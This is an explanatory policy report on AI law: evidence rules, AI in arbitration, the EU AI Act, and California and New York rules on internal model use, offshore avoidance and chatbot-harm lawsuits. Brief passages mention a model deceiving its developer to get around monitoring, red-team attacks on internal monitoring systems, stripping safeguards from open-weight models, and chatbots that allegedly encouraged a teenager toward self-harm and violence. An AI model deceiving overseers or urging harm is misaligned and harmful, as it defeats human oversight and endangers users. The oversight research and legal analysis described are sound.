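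The committee's redraft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude it, though an expert might get it admitted with validation studies.

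On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance this version. The changes were large enough to need a new round of public comment, and members first wanted technology experts to examine the text and help them judge whether courts needed a rule at all. LCJ, a lawyers' group, urged the committee to consider another problem in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Even if AI evidence is reliable enough to admit, the other side may be unable to test it at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

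The committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing media fabricated with AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the separate draft rule under discussion, Rule 901(c). Under this rule, a party that called a recording a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was one. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it was probably authentic, a higher standard than courts normally apply.

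In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of 931 judges said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Brinsa points out that this figure leaves out fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, federal prosecutors obtained an indictment using audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated. The fabrication emerged in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment in a public court too.

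The October meeting does not appear to have advanced either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which may predate the meeting, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

If Rule 707 took effect, it probably wouldn't push many disputes into arbitration. Arbitrators generally don't have to follow courtroom rules of evidence, so a party with weak AI evidence might prefer arbitration, but the other side would have to agree and would have good reason to refuse. The rule could matter more to companies writing contracts, before they know which of them will want to use such evidence. Criminal cases, where the rule's supporters see the most urgent problem, can't go to arbitration.

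### Court orders and arbitral guidelines

Some US judges have standing orders on AI, which are instructions for every case before them. In *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, Pemberton (2026) reports on a November 2026 panel where three judges discussed the value of these orders and the shortcomings of disclosure rules. In the account, which the litigation-software company Everlaw published, Pemberton favours practical limits on AI in judges' own offices over blanket bans, and warns that lawyers who file citations invented by AI without checking them face severe professional consequences.

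A disclosure duty of this kind mainly concerns what lawyers file. AI guidelines for arbitration, issued by private bodies such as the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, focus more on the arbitrator. Arbitration specialists broadly agree that arbitrators should not let AI replace their own analysis of the facts, law and evidence, and increasingly agree that arbitrators should disclose their use of it. On paper, an arbitrator who follows these norms may owe the parties more openness about AI than a judge whose only AI order concerns lawyers' filings.

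The main weakness of arbitral guidelines is that they are hard to enforce. A judge can penalise a lawyer who breaks a court order, but guidelines from a private body normally bind an arbitrator only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them, and a breach doesn't automatically undo the award. An arbitrator who misuses AI might lose future appointments or face a claim for breaking the terms of the appointment, but only if someone discovers the misuse, which often doesn't show in the award or the case file.

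### An AI system that drafts awards

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, together known as the AAA-ICDR, launched an "AI arbitrator" trained on past awards in construction disputes. Both parties have to agree to use it. The system drafts an award, and a trained human arbitrator reviews the draft and signs the final version.

An arbitral institution usually handles administration. It receives the claim, helps to appoint the tribunal and manages the costs, while the tribunal decides who wins. The Commission's draft nevertheless counts commercial arbitration institutions as alternative dispute resolution (ADR) bodies. Sixteen institutions objected in a joint letter, which the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) summarises. They asked the Commission to apply the AI Act's duties to AI that a tribunal uses to decide a case, and to leave out the institutions'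 administrative tools. The draft already excludes bodies that manage courts without deciding cases, and the institutions want the same treatment.

Appleton agrees that administrative tools should be exempt but warns against exempting institutions as such. If coverage depended only on who built the AI arbitrator, the AAA-ICDR could say that institutions merely administer cases, and a system that drafts awards would be exempt. A test based on what the system does makes the AAA-ICDR the provider and the human reviewer the deployer, and gives both of them duties. Appleton also cites arbitration scholar Rémy Gerbay's study of more than forty institutions, which found that some of their acts determine the outcome of a case even without AI.

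The two positions differ less than they seem to. The institutions' request would still cover the AI arbitrator, because the human arbitrator uses it to decide the case. But the SCC Arbitration Institute also says that institutions use AI only for administration, which is hard to reconcile with the AI arbitrator. The AAA-ICDR, one of the sixteen signatories, had launched its AI arbitrator eight months earlier.

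### What courts can catch afterwards

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award whose entire legal reasoning rested on authorities that did not exist. According to Appleton, the court found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abandoned his role of checking the result. It accepted that arbitrators may use reliable AI tools, as they may use research assistants and translators, if they remain responsible for the reasons. The court added that an award with some false references need not always be annulled, because the AI use may have been minimal or may have concerned a minor issue. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award.

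In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, John LaPaglia asked a US federal court to set aside an arbitration award in favour of the video-game company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the allegation was true or, if it was, whether the award should stand.

*ARIHQ* therefore shows that a court can undo an award when AI has done the arbitrator's job, even without a special AI law, but *LaPaglia* shows that the loser may never get such a ruling. Both cases also depended on the loser suspecting a problem. Invented authorities are relatively easy to spot because anyone with the award can look them up, but a misleading AI summary that the arbitrator read in private leaves nothing in the award to check.

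A judge can hide a misleading summary as easily as an arbitrator can. But courts usually publish their decisions, so outsiders can check the citations, and a party can ask a higher court to correct an error of law. Courts have far less power to correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, and outsiders may never see the award. Misuse of AI is therefore probably less likely to be detected in arbitration, which lowers the expected penalty even where the duties are identical. This could attract people who want to use AI carelessly, but the party harmed by the carelessness must also have agreed to arbitrate, often in a contract signed years earlier.

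### Should commercial arbitration be exempt?

Some scholars want the EU to take commercial arbitration off the AI Act's high-risk list. The EU has traditionally let companies decide how to run an arbitration, and the Act would end some of that freedom. Two companies could not agree to let an arbitrator rely on AI without human oversight, even if both understood the risk and wanted the lower cost. The scholars would keep consumer disputes on the list, because a consumer facing a large company has less power and often less legal help.

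Supporters of an exemption also argue that a large fine could ruin an individual arbitrator or a small institution, and that the paperwork could leave the market for arbitration tools to a few big suppliers. Arbitrators outside the EU have the added problem that they may not know whether the Act applies to them. They say authorities would struggle to enforce the duties because proceedings are confidential. The Commission could create the exemption by amending Annex III, or it could use its guidelines to exempt routine tools and keep the duties for those that directly affect outcomes.

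The argument from consent is convincing when two well-advised companies negotiate an arbitration clause. It is weaker when a small supplier has to accept a large customer's standard contract, which is also a commercial relationship. Cost is a reason to lighten the duties for all small users, including those outside arbitration. Confidentiality is at least as good a reason for stricter duties in arbitration as for lighter ones, since parties need more disclosure from an arbitrator when nobody else can see what happened.

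An exemption would also make the Act treat courts and arbitration differently, which it currently avoids. The same drafting tool, used on the same contract, would be high-risk when a judge used it but not when an arbitrator did. That might be acceptable if the duties existed only to protect weaker parties, but the Act also aims to protect fair trials. Appleton argues that the arbitration community should accept that arbitration is on the high-risk list and help the Commission define which uses belong there. This seems better for preventing venue shifting, because two companies would gain nothing by moving the same AI use from a judge to an arbitrator. The Article 6(3) exemption would still cover routine transcription and proofreading.

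### No evidence of a move to arbitration yet

No known data show that parties choose arbitration to avoid AI duties. There has been little to avoid so far, since neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Rule 707 is in force.

Any early response would most likely appear in new contracts. A clause that two companies sign in 2026 may govern a dispute in 2030, so they could choose a seat outside the EU now because they expect the duties to take effect. To detect this, researchers could compare the seats in new contracts before and after the Commission published its draft, separately for companies that expect to use AI in disputes and those that don't. But most commercial contracts are private, so arbitral institutions might have to supply the data, and they see a clause only if a dispute reaches them.

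A growing caseload for the AI arbitrator would not show that companies are using it to avoid the courts' AI rules. They might choose it because it is cheaper or faster than a human working alone, reasons that would apply even if courts had no AI rules.

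## What the rules say about internal use and foreign providers

Product-safety law usually takes effect when a company puts something on the market. This suits most household goods, which can't harm the public before they leave the factory, but an AI system can do important work without leaving the company that built it. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI was generating about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Such code can end up in products that the public uses, even if no customer or outside researcher sees the system that wrote it.

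Kwon and Casper compare how four sets of rules from 2025 treat AI systems that companies use internally: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill. They find three gaps. It is often unclear which internal systems the rules cover, the rules rely on assessments at fixed points although internal systems change constantly, and regulators can't find out for themselves what a company is running. All three gaps remain at the end of 2026, but the current texts differ from each other more than the comparison suggests.

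### Which unreleased systems the rules cover

California and New York regulate "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The framework must also explain how they review their safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Kwon and Casper also worry about internal systems that study users' behaviour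 to keep them on a platform for longer, but the duty would not normally cover these.

Neither state's law defines "extensively". A developer might give a model to 20 researchers for six months, or let it run training jobs unattended for a week, and argue in either case that the use was not extensive. New York could define the term, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new state office make rules to implement it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

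The amendment may have opened another gap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York used to define a large developer by computing power and now uses California's test, annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that is funded by investors and sells nothing could therefore train a very powerful model, use it for its own research and never count as large. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to give the state a framework or regular summaries of its internal risks. Established developers can't use this gap because revenue from their released products and their affiliates' revenue both count toward the threshold.

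The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's wording on a provider's "own use" seems to include in-house systems, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* identifies other ways the Act might apply. Supplying a system to its own business could count as placing it on the market, the company could be a deployer located in the EU, or people in the EU could use the system's output. A US developer that gave staff in a Dublin office access to an unreleased system might meet several of these tests.

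The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption doesn't cover a system that speeds up work on commercial models, because the system's purpose is to improve a product. Developers could reasonably reply that much of this work is research in any ordinary sense, and the limits of the exemption remain untested.

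The Act also treats a general-purpose model separately from the systems built around it, and the duties for models start only when a provider places one on the market. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think that giving an internal model tools and access to company servers would usually meet this test. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. The exemption would probably cover a model that sorts the developer's invoices but not one that writes code for the developer's next product.

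The federal bill would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, arguably including those for internal systems. Its main sanction, however, is a ban on deploying a model without complying. The bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a model the developer never released.

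| | Does it reach unreleased systems? | When must the developer reassess? | What does the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, with exceptions | When the developer judges that a change is material | General safety framework and serious incidents, and perhaps a detailed report |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, for catastrophic risk at large developers | When deciding on "extensive" internal use, with a yearly review of the framework | Risk summaries every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets |
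| RAISE (New York, from 2027) | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | Risk summaries every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts, plus who the developer is |
| Federal bill | In principle, but the main sanction applies only to release | Mainly before release | Code, data and weights, if it knows whom to ask |

### Systems that change after the assessment

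A released product has versions, partly because customers complain when it changes without warning. Without that constraint, the developer of an internal system can retrain it on company data every night, connect it to other systems, or split it into several variants.

Small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a company reassesses a model only when an update raises its test score by at least 10 percent, and the company makes 30 updates that each raise the score by 2 percent. No update meets the threshold, but the score ends up 81 percent higher, since 1.02^30 is about 1.81. The company would have caught this if it had compared each new version with the last one it assessed.

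The EU's code comes closest to dealing with the problem. It requires a new assessment when a model gains tools or computing power that materially change what it can do. But the developer decides which changes are material, and only has to act when it has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety case no longer holds.

California and New York rely more on scheduled reports. Kwon and Casper describe both laws as requiring quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but quarterly reporting is only the default. California's SB 53 lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" and inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, whereas New York's law requires the state's agreement. Annual reporting would therefore be easier to arrange in California, although an official could still dispute that a yearly schedule was reasonable.

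### What regulators can find out

Regulators depend on the company for information about an internal system. Neither state's law requires the company to hand over the test results behind its summaries. Kwon and Casper also point out that neither law gives the state an independent way to verify the summaries.

New York will at least know which developers to ask. From January, a large developer will have to file a statement naming itself, its main owners and its contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. A developer that fails to file will have to pay $1,000 for each day it is late. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but their statements don't have to name any internal systems. The federal bill has no such register, so the government could demand a company's model weights but might never learn that the company had a model it should ask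 about.

New York's office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, while the sharing power in California's SB 53 covers incident reports and employees' complaints but doesn't mention the summaries. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests.

Incident reports would fill only part of the gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days and, once New York's law applies, to New York within 72 hours. Most types of reportable incident require an actual injury or catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. The type most relevant to internal use is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. People outside the company would not normally be able to notice such deception.

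SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. RAISE has no equivalent. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI expects California's enforcement to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the Attorney General. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California's limit is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Morrison Foerster reports that New York's amendment cut RAISE's maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

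In Europe, the recital that determines whether the Act applies to internal models may also determine how much regulators learn about them. Kwon and Casper write that authorities will get only a general description of a developer's safety process for these models, because the code requires the detailed report when a model goes on the market. But they also argue that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market. If so, the detailed report should be due then too. The information gap is therefore either smaller than they suggest or a result of the Act not covering internal models.

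Regulators that do receive a report may still not learn much, because neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a developer must disclose about internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list that includes how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's computing power goes to internal use. They would apply the list to any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, even if the public can also use it. Otherwise a developer could end its reporting duty by releasing the model while still using it internally with far more access than any customer has.

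None of this shows that developers keep models internal because of the rules. Developers normally use models internally before release, and did so before these laws existed. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. A developer may also hold a model back because it is unfinished, expensive to run or dangerous if misused. If, after a law took effect, the delay between internal use and release grew more for the developers it covers than for others, that would be evidence of a shift. But developers rarely publish the dates needed to measure this.

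### Ordinary firms that build their own tools

Frontier rules don't cover most companies that build AI for their own use. An insurer with billions in revenue that adapts an existing model to sort claims is not a frontier developer in California or New York, because it did not itself use 10^26 operations to train the model. Those laws therefore impose no internal-use duties on it.

In the EU, the insurer's duties depend mainly on what it uses the tool for. A tool that forecasts lunch sales in the staff canteen brings few duties, whether the insurer builds it or buys it. Hiring, however, is on the Act's high-risk list, so if the insurer builds software to rank job applicants, it will have the duties of both provider and deployer from December 2027. If it buys the software, the vendor will have most of those duties. The Act therefore gives an ordinary firm a reason to buy high-risk tools rather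 than build them, whereas a loophole for in-house use would encourage building.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce than rules on vendors, because an authority can ask a vendor for a list of its customers but has no similar way to discover a tool that one firm built for its own personnel department. US health regulators had a similar problem with laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of selling. Sometimes even the firm doesn't know that AI is in use, because employees use it without telling the firm.

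### What developers have promised

The largest developers have recently adopted their own rules for internal use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different protections for each stage: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. Most of the laws don't set conditions that a model must meet before internal use begins.

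The changes followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI says it now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those in aviation, as a goal it hasn't reached.

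In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei commits Anthropic to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait applies only to that research, so Anthropic can still use the model internally for other work, including safety research and ordinary office work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require a longer one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, gives the length he wants as 60 to 90 days.

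Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines that AI-driven research might need only six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would add 84 days, or fewer if the company could do other useful work in the meantime. His objection to the length is fair, but the wait has one advantage over the state laws as a precedent for regulation. It starts when training ends, so nobody has to decide whether internal use is "extensive".

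Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps the promise. If a model finishes training on 1 March and reaches the public on 15 April, they see only the release date. They would need the company's records to learn when training finished, and its usage logs to learn whether researchers started using the model on 3 March. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure on-site environment. The protocols also cover the assessors' conflicts of interest and when they may publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;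 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Even limited access can reveal problems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator reading a summary of those systems would probably have missed these vulnerabilities, but Anthropic invited Rein voluntarily.

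State law gives these promises a little legal force. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into the framework the law requires, breaking that promise could itself be a violation. The Attorney General would still need someone to reveal the breach.

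### Foreign providers and output "used in the Union"

The AI Act also applies when people use a system's output in the EU, so a foreign supplier can't avoid it just by keeping the system on a server abroad. A Paris employer might send 2,000 applications to a contractor in India, which ranks them with its own software and sends back a list of 50 names. The Act applies to the contractor because the employer uses the list in the EU, even though the contractor and its software are in India.

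It is less clear how far the test extends to internal systems. If a US developer's unreleased model writes part of a program that the developer then sells in Germany, Germans are using something the model produced. A broad reading would bring almost every coding system at an international software company under the Act. On a narrow reading, the output is only the code that the company's engineers received from the model in the United States. A developer that wanted to stay outside the Act would prefer the narrow reading.

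The Act also requires certain foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU, who keeps the provider's documents available and answers the authorities' questions. Yew and colleagues note that some commentators see these provisions as an attempt to stop companies from avoiding the Act by relocating, but argue that similar opportunities remain. The representative gives the authorities a contact but may not have enough money to pay the provider's fine, and a provider that intends to ignore the Act is unlikely to appoint one.

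Suppose an authority fines a foreign provider €5 million, and the provider has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. To collect the fine, the authority would need help from the provider's home country, where courts are often unwilling to enforce another government's penalties. If the provider earns €200,000 a year from European customers, it would lose far less by giving up that income than by paying the fine.

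The authority usually does better to act against someone closer than the foreign provider. The Act also puts duties on importers, distributors and deployers, and a Paris employer that relies on an unlawful ranking has assets in Paris that the authority can reach. New York's hiring law similarly makes employers responsible for their vendors' software. This approach does little when the users are private individuals, or when they want what the foreign provider offers and don't intend to report it.

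Location raises a similar problem in lawsuits over copying during AI training. Copyright law generally applies country by country, so claimants may have to show that the copying happened in the country where they are suing. The developer usually holds the records that would show where it happened.

### The offshore argument

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), an article for the legal site Lawfare, argues that AI will follow the path of offshore finance. For instance, a firm that wants to produce election disinformation could set up a holding company in Bermuda, license a model from Ireland, rent a data centre in Brazil and send the profits to Guernsey. Each step might be lawful where it happens, and no single country could see or stop the whole scheme.

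The comparison rests on features that money and software share. Both cross borders almost instantly, both are hard to seize, and investigators need several governments to cooperate before they can trace either. Some governments also profit from being lenient. Nussbaum points to shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter safety and labour rules elsewhere. He argues that this should be easier with software than with something as large and visible as a ship. Venue shifting can also happen within a country, as when American companies incorporate in Delaware.

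Nussbaum's AI schemes are hypothetical. The one real response to regulation he mentions is OpenAI temporarily cutting off ChatGPT in Italy, which was a market exit rather than a move offshore. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* similarly predicted in March 2026 that developers facing burdensome audits "might move development" to laxer countries, but it gives no cases either. The shipping comparison also has a limit, because a ship registered in Panama still has to enter other countries' ports, where officials can inspect it. An offshore AI company that wants paying customers in Europe likewise has to deal with people whom European authorities can reach.

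Open-weight models are a harder test for the argument, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A company in Munich can run one on its own computers without a foreign host, a shell company or an account that anyone could suspend, so going offshore would add expense and bring no benefit.

The legal problem also changes. An authority can punish the Munich company, which is a deployer with an address and a bank account, but it would struggle to discover a violation. Nussbaum expected models to become smaller and spread, but he proposed enlisting large technology companies as watchdogs, much as governments made banks report suspicious transactions. That doesn't work when users run a model without going through another company.

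*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines this weakness in a review of twenty ways to monitor or control AI while people are using it. Commercial providers already have the technology for fifteen of them, but those fifteen work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not very skilled. Anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can remove the safeguards inside it. Rules that rely on cloud providers to identify their customers would miss people who run models on their own machines.

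Offshore hosts would still be useful to people who can't afford the hardware for a large model, or who want a service that no domestic company will sell them. But for many users who want to avoid scrutiny, the easiest unregulated option is probably to run a model on their own computers.

### Lawful ways around the AI Act

The manoeuvres that Yew and colleagues collect fall into three tiers, according to how much of the Act a company avoids. In the first, the company stays entirely outside the Act's scope, for example by keeping a system's output out of the EU. In the second, it accepts that the Act covers its field but claims an exemption, such as those for scientific research and open-source software. In the third, it accepts that the Act applies but seeks a category with lighter obligations, perhaps by arguing that its system is not high-risk or that another company is the provider.

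The precedents come from other industries. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules. An AI developer that described its internal coding system as a research project would be doing something similar. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental standards than a passenger car. This resembles what a developer would be doing if it kept a model just below a computing threshold.

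Developers could plausibly avoid the thresholds because computing power during training is only one source of a model's ability. Ansari describes how a developer could train a model with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26 and make up the difference by letting it work longer on each question or try many answers. That model would fall below both the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the states' threshold of 10^26. SB 53 and RAISE partly guard against a different method, building on an earlier model, because they count the computing power used for both the original training and later changes, but they don't count the power a model uses to answer questions.

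Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act as of 2025, and the Act's high-risk duties still don't apply. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so researchers are more likely to find early cases of avoidance among frontier developers than among employers or insurers.

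## Disputes about AI that end in private settlement or arbitration

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida, along with the company's two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" (quoted in the newspaper Dawn), but they did not disclose the terms. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case.

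Duffy reported for CNN that the same defendants had settled four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The five cases were among the first lawsuits over chatbot harm to young people, and none reached a verdict.

### What a settlement stops

An American lawsuit reveals information in stages, and a settlement ends the process at whatever stage it has reached. The first stage is the complaint, which is usually public. A judge then decides whether the claims can go ahead. If they can, the case moves to discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. Much of this evidence stays confidential until someone uses it at trial. A trial produces findings about what happened, and an appeal can produce a precedent that binds lower courts.

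*Garcia* reached discovery. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing the main claims. AI CERTs, a training company, writes that her ruling opened the way to evidence about internal risk assessments and how well the app's content filters worked. Because the case settled, no jury will weigh that evidence. Conway's ruling is still public and other lawyers can cite it, but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

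Courts therefore still haven't decided whether a chatbot's maker should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof that it was careless. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who opposes strict liability because it could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. Garcia argued for strict liability, and an appeal in her case could have led a higher court to consider both arguments.

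A settlement can also keep other victims from learning that they may have a claim. Many parents heard about Garcia's case because it was in the news for more than a year. If she had settled before suing, another family whose child had similar conversations might have thought their case was unique.

### How an arbitration clause works

People usually settle after a dispute has begun, but with an arbitration clause they give up a court hearing in advance, often by clicking a button when they open an account. Most such clauses come with a class-action waiver, which stops users from combining their claims in one case.

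The class action waiver matters most when many people each lose a little. In May 2026 a user brought a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, puts the possible damages at $5,000 per violation and cites the plaintiff's estimate that millions of people were affected. A class of one million users with one violation each could claim $5 billion, while a user who has to arbitrate alone could claim only $5,000, which might not cover a lawyer's fees. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that users could send ChatGPT a message without noticing the line saying they accept the terms, so a court might decide they never agreed to arbitrate.

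The Federal Arbitration Act requires US courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless ordinary contract law, such as the rules on fraud, gives a reason not to. In 2011 the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* that the Act overrides state rules against class-action waivers in consumer contracts. A company sued by a user can therefore ask the judge to pause the case and send it to an arbitrator. The judge normally checks whether the parties formed an agreement and whether it covers the dispute. Some contracts include a delegation clause, which leaves the second question to the arbitrator.

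### Two Texas families

Character.AI used a delegation clause against two Texas families who sued in December 2024. One of the mothers, A.F., told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F* (2025) that chatbots had encouraged her autistic son to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In its motion to compel arbitration, which she attached, Character.AI argues that her son ticked a box accepting the terms when he created his account. She said he was 15 at the time.

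The families argued that Character.AI's arbitration clause couldn't bind children. Character.AI replied that under federal appeals court rulings a minor's contract is valid until the minor cancels it, and that the arbitrator, not the judge, has to decide whether the minor has done so. MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports that Google and the founders also wanted arbitration, although the parents had signed nothing. The parents complained that this left them "no practical choice" but to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025).

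In April 2025 Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration. His written order referred only to reasons he had stated aloud and did not explain them, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). A.F. testified that September that the company had then refused to take part. By October one of the two families had won a partial award. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that the court let that family's case resume after hearing that the arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover the claims.

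The family spent about six months establishing that it didn't have to arbitrate. An arbitrator chosen under the company's own terms ruled against the company, so arbitration doesn't always favour the side that wrote the contract. But the arbitration still delayed the public case, and less than three months later the defendants were settling chatbot suits in several states. JURIST lists Texas among those states but doesn't name the case, so it is unclear whether this family's claim was among the settled suits.

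Courts have also sent children's claims against other kinds of technology company to arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Roblox Succeeds in Bid to Send Kids’ Data Suit to Arbitrator* (2026) describes a ruling in favour of the gaming platform Roblox, which had given clear enough notice of its arbitration clause. In a case against the streaming company Roku, a judge held six children to terms that only their parents had accepted, according to *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026). However, Volker (2025), in *Arbitration in the Fifth*, cites a Texas case against the drone maker DJI as an example of how hard such terms can be to enforce when a minor downloads an app.

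### What users currently agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, require individual users to arbitrate disputes. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and they can take individual claims to a small claims court. Those who do neither must try to resolve the problem informally for up to 60 days before starting arbitration. The terms limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows.

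OpenAI also has a procedure for large numbers of similar claims. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups their claims into batches of up to 50. A thousand ChatGPT users with the same complaint would go before as many as 20 arbitrators, who could each reach a different conclusion. Batching makes small claims cheaper to bring, but it doesn't produce a public ruling that applies to all users.

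Unlike Character.AI's clause, OpenAI's leaves disputes about enforceability to the courts in San Francisco. A family like A.F.'s could therefore immediately ask a judge whether the clause can bind a child. A parent raised this issue in a proposed class action in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). No court has ruled on it.

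Character.AI's terms still required arbitration and waived class actions in May 2026, according to the contract tracker ConductAtlas (2026). Terms.Law (2026), an automated review of the company's terms, also lists a one-year limit for bringing claims. Such a limit could bar claims from parents who discover their child's conversations late.

A.F. told the Senate that her son's contract capped Character.AI's liability at $100. The company denied offering her that amount or asserting the cap in her case, according to Ars Technica's *After child’s trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*. One of her lawyers replied by pointing to the cap in the company's terms.

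### Cases that stay public

Arbitration clauses bind users but not governments, and Character.AI's terms state that public agencies may seek relief on a user's behalf. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these cases and five new private complaints.

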